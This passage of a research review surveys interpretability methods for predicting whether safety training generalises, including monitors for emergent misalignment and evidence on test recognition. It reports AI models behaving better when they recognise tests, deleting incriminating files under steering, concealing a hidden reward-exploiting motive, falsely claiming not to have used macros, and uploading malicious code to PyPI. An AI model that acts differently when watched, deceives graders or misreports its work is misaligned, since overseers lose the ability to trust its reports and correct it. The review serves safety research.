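1. Run the model on the new prompt. Record its answer, a, and the contents of the country subspace.
2. Choose k familiar prompts about other cities that the model answers correctly.
3. Run the model on each of these, replacing the contents of its country subspace with the recorded ones. Call the resulting answers a₁ to aₖ.
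4. Compute the share of these answers that match a:

score = (1/k) Σ 1[aᵢ = a],

where 1[aᵢ = a] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they do not.

One of the new kinds of prompt gave the model two examples of cities in Suriname, then asked about a city in another country. Suppose the city is Lyon and the model answers "Suriname", but nine of ten patched runs answer "France". The score is then 0.1, so the method predicts that the model's answer is wrong. The country subspace held the right country, but the model produced its answer some other way, perhaps by copying the examples. If the model had answered "France", the score would have been 0.9. The researcher can make these predictions without knowing where Lyon is.

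Value probing takes less compute because it avoids the repeated runs. The researchers train a linear classifier to read the country from the subspace, using only familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. For a new prompt, the score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any country. A score of 0.97 means the activation looks like a clear representation of a familiar country. If the score is only 0.4, the activation lies near a boundary between countries, and the method predicts a mistake.

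Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks, with two changes to the prompts in each:

| Task | Changes to the prompts |
|---|---|
| Find the name that occurs only once | Chinese names; reworded prompt |
| Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | Different language; examples all from one country |
| Answer multiple-choice questions | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
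| Hide all knowledge of Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded prompt |

Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions for eight of the ten changes. It improved the average AUC by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which included the model's confidence in its answer and ordinary probes trained to tell correct from incorrect answers. On the task with names, a probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.822 on familiar prompts. When the researchers reworded the prompt, the AUC fell to 0.444, which means the probe rated wrong answers above right ones slightly more often than the reverse.

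Restricting the probe to the subspace that the model uses for this task solved only part of the problem. The same kind of probe, applied to that subspace, fell from 0.914 to 0.665 on the reworded prompts, while value probing, which used the same subspace, stayed at about 0.80. Even within that subspace, a probe trained on right and wrong answers can learn incidental features of the familiar prompts.

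The Harry Potter task comes closest to a safety intervention. Huang and colleagues call it unlearning, but it changes only the system prompt, which tells the model to pretend not to know anyone or anything from the books. The user then asks which book a passage comes from. When Huang and colleagues reworded the question, the last-token probe's score fell from 0.940 to 0.648. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.772 on the reworded question, and the model's own confidence, which is available with every answer, scored 0.739. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeats, so the causal method had no clear advantage over confidence here.

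The method also requires an account of how the model should solve the task, though Huang and colleagues argue that a partial account can be enough. For the multiple-choice questions, they knew only how the model selects an option, not how it works out the law or the algebra, and their method still did well when they added the misleading option. But they chose changes that left the correct way of solving each task intact. Moving from chat to agent work may change what the model has to work out, because the harm can depend on what a command does when another program runs it.

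The method is also limited in practice because it has to run the model on each new input to score it. A developer could use it to flag suspicious answers during deployment. Using it before deployment to predict whether the model will still refuse in agent work would require a representative set of agent inputs, and a developer who had those could simply observe whether the model refuses.

### Must a predictive feature be causal?

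Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour on new inputs. But Li and colleagues found useful predictors that the models did not need, and some that worked against the predicted rule. The two studies made different comparisons, so their findings mostly do not conflict.

Li and colleagues predicted differences between models. If models that learn the nesting rule also tend to develop a certain attention pattern, the pattern helps predict which models have learned the rule, whether or not it causes them to follow it. They compare this with genetic studies that link red hair to people's response to painkillers, where nobody thinks the hair causes the response. We can trust such a link for new models trained in much the same way, but less so for others, as the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 suggests.

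Huang and colleagues predicted differences between a single model's answers. In that setting, a feature the model doesn't use can predict correctness only because it happens to correlate with something the model does use. New wording can easily break that correlation, as it did for the last-token probe.

A feature that causally affects a model's output may still be a poor predictor of its behaviour. Huang and colleagues found subspaces in early layers that strongly affected the model's answers but only weakly predicted whether those answers were correct, probably because the model computes what they encode equally well whether its answer will be right or wrong. Similarly, an agent may need to represent the recipient of a bank transfer whether it refuses the transfer or carries it out. If so, finding that representation would not show which it will do.

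A marker of the kind Li and colleagues found requires many comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known, but frontier developers train few models at full scale. Counterfactual simulation requires an account of how the model reaches its decision, and research on refusal directions still leaves much of refusal unexplained. Neither approach is therefore ready to predict whether a particular model will refuse when acting as an agent.

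### Tools that only read activations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal evidence helps predict how language models behave in ordinary conversations, where nobody has worked out the mechanism beforehand. Their automated system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt, and reruns the model to see whether the behaviour changes.

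In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing the function randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and the claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a tool that read Gemma's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each direction;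 an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations; and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words.

| Evidence available to Claude | AUC on 1,294 claims |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

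None of the tools helped. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the model under study, with more tool calls, and with GPT-5.5 making the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell considerably with two of the tools, from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder and to 0.746 with the sparse autoencoder.

The tools influenced Claude's predictions, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever a connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated such a connection for only 3 of 479 true claims. Its outputs also made Claude more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect, so accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones.

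Karvonen and colleagues let Claude read activations but not change them, so their finding does not refute Huang and colleagues' result. Patching activations would have come close to running the experiment that Claude was supposed to predict. Counterfactual simulation is a form of patching, and it also starts from a mechanism that researchers have already identified. Together, the two studies suggest that reading activations without patching or a known mechanism adds little to what a capable reader can infer from the text.

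The same tools have helped investigators discover what narrowly fine-tuned models had learned. Narrow training leaves traces that stand out because they are unrelated to the prompt, whereas the causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt already. The effects of broad safety training may be more like ordinary behaviour than like these traces. If so, the tools' success at finding implanted quirks is little evidence that they are useful for judging safety training.

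The edits in CHIVE were mostly small, and most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, so the test is quite different from checking whether refusals will carry over to agent work. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues say that more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer internal representations. But they find it discouraging that the tools failed where the causes were simple and easy to check, and they recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only "suggestive evidence".

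They also trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly, but after the same training, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The experiment therefore gave no evidence that a model has access to its own internals that an outsider lacks.

### Watching a model during fine-tuning

The most accurate predictions address a narrower question, whether a model is developing emergent misalignment during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

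Before fine-tuning, they found a direction in each model's activations for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait t, they gave the model instructions to display it or to do the opposite, and computed

dₜ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations under the two kinds of instruction. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged its activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction since the start. A statistical model then converted these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6 per cent.

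The monitor was fitted on four training datasets, including insecure code and bad medical advice, and tested on three others. On 468 checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in training, it had an AUC of 0.989. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms. A monitor that replaced the traits with seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 37 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints, and one that used random directions missed 44 per cent.

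The monitor also needed more than the first principal component. This component accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variation in how the models moved, but a monitor that used it alone missed 19 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Two versions of Llama had moved almost equally far along it, although one gave misaligned answers 4 per cent of the time and the other 29 per cent.

Nghiem and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning of any kind would trigger the alarm. They trained copies of each model on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or sensible answers. In Llama, the sensible answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as the dangerous ones did. The monitor still distinguished the two kinds of training well, with a false alarm rate of 0.9 per cent. This closely matched control, which few studies of internal change include, makes the study considerably more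 convincing.

Still, the new datasets were fairly similar to the old ones. The number sequences did not make these models misaligned, so all the dangerous test runs came from risky financial advice and from misleading medical, legal and security advice. Both resemble the bad medical advice used for fitting. In a separate analysis that withheld all the harmful-advice datasets from fitting, the monitor missed only 7.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Withholding the extreme-sports data as well, the only other set that had made every model misaligned, raised the miss rate to 68 per cent. The monitor can work on a new subject if it is fitted on enough examples of training that went wrong.

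Reading activations on neutral prompts also detects misalignment more than it forecasts it. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen and afterwards in four. The method is still useful because it takes fewer resources than repeatedly testing a model's behaviour, but it leaves open whether a model that behaves well on current tests will misbehave on other kinds of input.

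The monitor was less reliable when the training process changed than when the data did. When the researchers updated all of a model's weights instead of a small added set, it missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. The same version of the monitor missed all dangerous checkpoints on a larger Qwen model without new calibration, and 16 per cent after it was refitted on that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned at the start. To calibrate the monitor, a frontier developer would therefore need to deliberately misalign copies of its own model. This would give the developer a detector for harmful training, but Nghiem and colleagues did not test whether similar measurements can be used to predict how far the benefits of safety training will spread.

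### Forecasting what training will spread to

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) studied that wider problem in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They fine-tuned three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, to display each of 24 traits, then measured the effect on the other traits. One unwelcome effect was that training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

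The researchers compared several ways of forecasting these side effects. They scored each one by rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecast puts the effects in exactly the right order and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Forecast based on | Rank correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to display the trait, without training | 0.58 |
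| The average effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | Up to 0.35 |
| The model's own predictions | 0.24 |

All the best forecasts came from observing behaviour. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base and measured how each copy's average activation had shifted on neutral prompts. A direction common to all the copies made up about half the size of each shift. After they removed it, traits that were opposites in behaviour were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs, so the activations poorly reflected how the traits were related in behaviour. They did not use the shifts to forecast the side effects, so nobody knows how such a forecast would compare with 0.71.

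Internal representations can nevertheless affect how far training generalises. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned small Pythia language models that had been pretrained identically except for the random seed. The models learned facts about invented people, such as which city a person lived in and which country the city was in. They were then asked for the person's country, which required combining two facts. Scores among the 410-million-parameter models ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. When the researchers trained a weaker model to imitate a better one's representations in a late layer, its score rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Imitating an earlier layer helped little more than a control that did not use a better model.

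This is causal evidence that a model's internals before fine-tuning can determine what it learns from the fine-tuning data. But the researchers already knew how well the models they imitated had performed, and a developer with a single new model does not have that information.

Lee and colleagues call detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for interpretability. They suggest measuring how stable a model is when its inputs change in ways that should not matter, which requires no labelled examples from the new setting. In the running example, the developer could rewrite harmful chat requests as tool tasks with the same consequences and check whether the model still represents them as harmful. If it did not, the developer would have good reason to expect the safety training to generalise poorly. The developer would still have to test the refusals themselves, because the models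 that Rodríguez and colleagues studied still represented harm in the tool setting after they had largely stopped refusing.

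## How developers use internal evidence about trained models

A developer who tests refusals directly still has to ask whether the model behaves the same way in real use. Recent models often detect that a scenario is artificial, and a model that behaves well only in those cases would pass the test but misbehave once deployed. Anthropic has used internal evidence to check for this in several of its models. So far, the evidence has been more useful for finding weaknesses in good test results than for confirming that good behaviour will generalise.

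### A perfect score on a test the model recognised

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test consisting of 100 synthetic honeypots. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, misbehaved in none of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11 per cent. But in more than 80 per cent of its responses, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

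Anthropic had noticed that models rarely do anything harmful once their responses mention that they are being tested. Researchers could discard those responses and score the rest, but that works only if a model mentions every test it recognises. Anthropic decided not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. It explains in the model's system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it expected the model to recognise the scenarios even when its responses didn't mention this.

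To check whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early snapshot from post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text) with the finished model. The feature whose activity grew most on the honeypots responds to fake or suspicious content. Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety discussions also became more active on one or more misalignment tests. The researchers measured activity on the honeypots only while the model read the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the growth there. Feature activity hardly changed on ordinary documents.

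The lists of fastest-growing features also included colons in structured data and word fragments, so the researchers used judgement in picking these four. They backed up the choice with a method that uses only the model's outputs. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every candidate a score called a logit. The researchers exaggerated the difference between two models by computing

amplified logits = new + α(new − old),

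where "new" and "old" are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model. With α = 0 this is simply Sonnet 4.5, and with α = 1 the differences double. The amplified model called scenarios tests more often, and sometimes did so where Sonnet 4.5 had not.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* said the model appeared to learn to recognise when it was being set up. Anthropic's interpretation is slightly different, and draws on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) finding that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked to. On this view, the model may have had the ability from early in post-training and merely given it more weight later.

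### Suppressing the recognition

The researchers then steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent test recognition. Ten were features from the autoencoder, including the four above. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same strength.

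Every one of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. On the honeypots, some also made it misbehave, at rates of up to 8 or 9 per cent, though most stayed between 0 and 5 per cent. The random features reduced remarks about testing by less and produced no misbehaviour at all. Results on two other tests were weaker:

| Test | Responses that mention testing | Misbehaviour, unaltered | Highest rate with suppression | Claude Sonnet 4 |
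|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The random controls make this study stronger than most that steer with a feature chosen for its effect, because they show that the misbehaviour was not just a result of disturbing the model strongly. The comparison is fair for the ten features but looser for the four prompt-based directions, whose strengths varied. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction might combine test recognition with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would weaken both. The company considers this unlikely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad conduct.

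In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an agent that could delete files showing it had broken company rules. Normally it refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction for "undergoing testing", it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about whether to delete the files, which is unusual for misbehaviour in these scenarios, so the steering may simply have made it think less carefully.

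Suppression shows that these directions can control the behaviour. To test whether they also influence it without intervention, the researchers collected 1,000 honeypot responses from the early snapshot, since the finished model mentioned testing too often for a useful comparison. Among responses that did not mention testing, the four features' activity was only slightly better than chance at predicting which were misaligned. The features may have little influence, or they may be active on all the honeypots because all of them look artificial, in which case they could not explain why the model behaves better on some than on others. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing honeypots with realistic cases.

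### What the result says about real use

The figure of 8 or 9 per cent is an unreliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave outside a test. It is the highest of 14 results on 100 prompts, and sampling error alone would make anything from about 4 to 16 per cent plausible. It could be too high if steering damaged the model's reasoning, or too low if the model still recognised the test in some other way. It also comes from an altered model in an artificial scenario, so it may not predict how an unaltered model would behave in a real company's email system.

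The result does undermine the argument that a model which never misbehaves on the honeypots will not misbehave in similar situations in real use. That argument assumes the model behaves the same whether or not a situation looks like a test, and this model apparently did not. The honeypots were weak evidence anyway, because they closely resembled training scenarios.

Other findings suggest that much of the improvement was real. When recognition of tests was suppressed, the early snapshot misbehaved more than the finished model, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Later training had therefore improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests. The finished model never did worse than Sonnet 4 under suppression. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model also improved on tests with too little context for it to tell them apart from real use.

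Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its testers. It suspects that recognising a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles. In automated audits, where another model acts out many scenarios, suppression mainly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions, and did not make it pursue harmful goals of its own. No feature related to deception or secrecy stood out among those that training had changed, but Anthropic warns that this does not conclusively rule out strategic deception.

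Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden problem. An internal search finds the problem half the time if it exists, and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time if it does not.

| Result of the search | Chance of a hidden problem afterwards |
|---|---|
| Finds something | 53% |
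| Finds nothing | 5.5% |

Finding nothing only halves the chance of a problem, whereas a warning from the search multiplies it by five. If the search caught 99 per cent of such problems, finding nothing would be far more reassuring, because it would lower the chance to about 0.1 per cent. But researchers seldom know how often a search would find a kind of problem they have never seen. A claim that safety training generalises can also fail for many reasons, and showing that one of them applies is enough to weaken it, while confirming it requires ruling them all out.

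### Turning activations into text

Researchers who search for features have to decide what to look for and what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes this easier. Anthropic used it to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs, z, about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

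‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns to predict h from the text, while reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to accurate reconstructions. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstruction should suffer.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the passages the activations came from. During the later training, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far.

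They measured success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. Their tools scored 0.6 to 0.8. As with a PCA plot, the unexplained variance could contain the information a safety researcher needs.

### Checking the text against other evidence

The tool's descriptions often contain false details. A description of a passage about a Korean dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by other means.

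Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian. Long before the reply, the descriptions had suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

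In another test, the researchers asked the model to do a sum with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, supported this. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, but did not conclude that it had planned to deceive.

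They also used the tool to check whether the model recognised tests without saying so. For each response, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens and counted the response as showing recognition if any description referred to a test. Two of 50 real coding sessions met this criterion, and both were conversations about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned testing in its answers.

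Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. Steering Opus 4.6 towards test recognition raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within the noise. These checks show that the measure tracks recognition, but it does not estimate how strongly the model suspects a test. On the blackmail scenario, it missed some recognition the model had stated openly, because the 50 random tokens seldom fell near the remark.

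Detecting recognition also does not show that the recognition affects behaviour. The researchers came closer to showing such an effect in a toy experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but told it in the system prompt that even numbers earned a reward. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They took the tool's description of the activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and steered with the difference. This made the model give odd numbers more often than steering with a random direction did. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not recur in the public version of the model.

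### What the tool can miss

In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model exploited supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and concealed this. Agents with the tool sometimes identified the motive without access to the training data, something agents using sparse autoencoders had not done reliably.

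That success depended on the layer. A tool trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the flaws in the scoring system. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the motive behind them. An auditor who used only the later layer could have concluded that the model had odd habits with no common purpose.

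The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might also infer things that the activation does not contain. It may be unable to express some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so auditors can examine only parts of a long agent session. The tool can still produce useful hypotheses, even though it did not improve predictions in CHIVE of whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

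### Later models

Anthropic now regularly uses the same kind of evidence in its assessments. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded the work, which it had not put in writing.

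Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest, but anyone who relies on tests still has a problem, because a model that can tell tests from real use can behave differently in each.

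Believing that a situation is artificial doesn't always make a model behave better. In September 2026, Anthropic described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the transcript to make this evidence plainer, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but still took offensive actions. In Sonnet 4.5, a sense of unreality had accompanied restraint. Developers therefore need further experiments to tell whether a feature for "this is a test" will make a model behave better or worse.

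According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in their tests, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. Suppressing test recognition in the newer models, with random directions as a control, would provide direct evidence on this question.

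### An outside review

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* explains why the company considered catastrophic harm from misaligned models unlikely. One of its claims is that severe, undetected misalignment that appears in all situations is very unlikely. Anthropic based this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training methods it had used, and its alignment assessment. It was less confident that it could stop the harm if such misalignment did exist, so a lot depends on whether the assessment would have detected it. The report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

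METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if one existed.

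As in the invented search, a reassuring result means little if the method would probably have given it anyway. A conclusion that rests on limited capabilities also does not carry over to a more capable model, even one with identical training and equally good test scores. The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The verdict is on Anthropic's case as a whole, not on interpretability in particular.

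Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

### Interpretability as a test of alignment

Some researchers and developers expect internal evidence to fill this gap. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared interpretability to a medical scan and hoped that by 2027 it would reliably detect most problems in models. Such a scan could provide an independent check, because training a model to give good answers does not necessarily train it to have reassuring internals. After the Sonnet 4.5 study, Anthropic recommended making internal audits a standard part of safety testing before release,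 but did not present them as sufficient. It said that even a perfect understanding of a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not justify confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to become reliable enough to certify that an advanced model is safe. On this view, internal evidence is still useful because it can catch some failures that other methods miss, but it is imperfect and belongs alongside behavioural tests and monitoring.

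The two sides would make many of the same decisions today. Both would have run the Sonnet 4.5 experiments and taken the result as a reason to distrust the honeypot score. They differ over what to conclude when a thorough audit finds nothing. Researchers can get some idea of how reassuring such an audit should be by planting problems in models and counting how many the auditors find, as in the Haiku 3.5 experiment. But they design planted problems to be discoverable in principle, and auditors who find most of these may still miss problems that arise by accident in training.

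## Controls that would make internal evidence convincing

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) report putting a dead salmon in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. fMRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and researchers usually test each voxel to see whether its signal changes with the task. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon that apparently responded to the photographs. A typical scan contains about 130,000 voxels, so even if each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a scan will produce about 130 false alarms. Researchers can correct for the number of tests, but at the time many did not.

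*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the internals of AI models has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can find plausible explanations in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In one demonstration, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an early language model. Several principal components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

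Correcting for the number of tests would remove those correlations. It would not rule out a result that is far better than guessing but no better than the same method achieves on a network with random weights. Such results are common because a random network scrambles its input consistently. The word "terrible" still affects the activations, and a probe can learn to detect that effect.

### Explanations as estimates

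*Dead Salmons* proposes that researchers treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They would state which behaviour to explain, which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will measure the fit. They would then report the uncertainty and compare the result with named alternatives.

The simplest alternative is that the method would have done equally well on a random network. To test this, a researcher applies the method to the real network, then to B copies with random weights, and computes

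p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none of them matches the real network, and 0.095 if one does.

The researchers applied this test to probes on the trained BERT, using 100 random copies. Probes on every layer predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable. The researchers also used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The input vectors, which represent the words before the first layer, explained about 45 per cent of the variation. After the vectors passed through random layers, they explained about 38 per cent, and the trained model's final layers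 explained clearly more than 38 per cent. So the model had learned something about geography, but a large part of the probe's success came from the input vectors.

A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe's success is not evidence that the layers computed it.

Scores used to evaluate sparse autoencoders can also fail to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Researchers often have a language model label each of an autoencoder's features, then score the label by how well another model can use it to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared these scores in trained and randomised Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell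 to chance only when the researchers replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

The features themselves did differ. Most of those in the random networks responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A good average score therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned, although some of its features may well reflect learning.

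Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder and left the language model intact. Autoencoders with one component fixed at its random starting values, or held close to them, scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. Some of these autoencoders were not entirely random, because they could still rotate each direction by up to 37 degrees from its starting point. Still, the results make it harder to treat a high score as proof that the directions are the model's own.

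The scoring procedure can also be at fault. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model is given a feature's label and a passage with some words marked, then judges whether the marked words fit the label. In one large public collection, the passages were nearly always centred on the word that activated the feature most. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the central word was marked had an accuracy of 0.979 without using the label, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, but a rule that used only the number of marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, reached 0.969. On passages without the position cue, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the feature's activity when it was given the right label and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label.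 That comparison is much better evidence that the labels mean something.

Random baselines do not help when several explanations fit equally well. *Dead Salmons* gives the example of a network that copies its input into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged, so a researcher who uses only this test could conclude that the network works through A alone, B alone or both. Setting either unit to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that both units affect it.

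The running example has the same problem, because ordinary harmful chat requests contain both harm and its typical phrasing. The developer needs inputs that contain only one of them.

### Sham fine-tuning

A random network is a weak baseline for a safety study, because the model would probably outperform it even before safety training. To find out what the safety content of the training changed, the developer can compare the model with one given sham fine-tuning, which matches the training in everything else.

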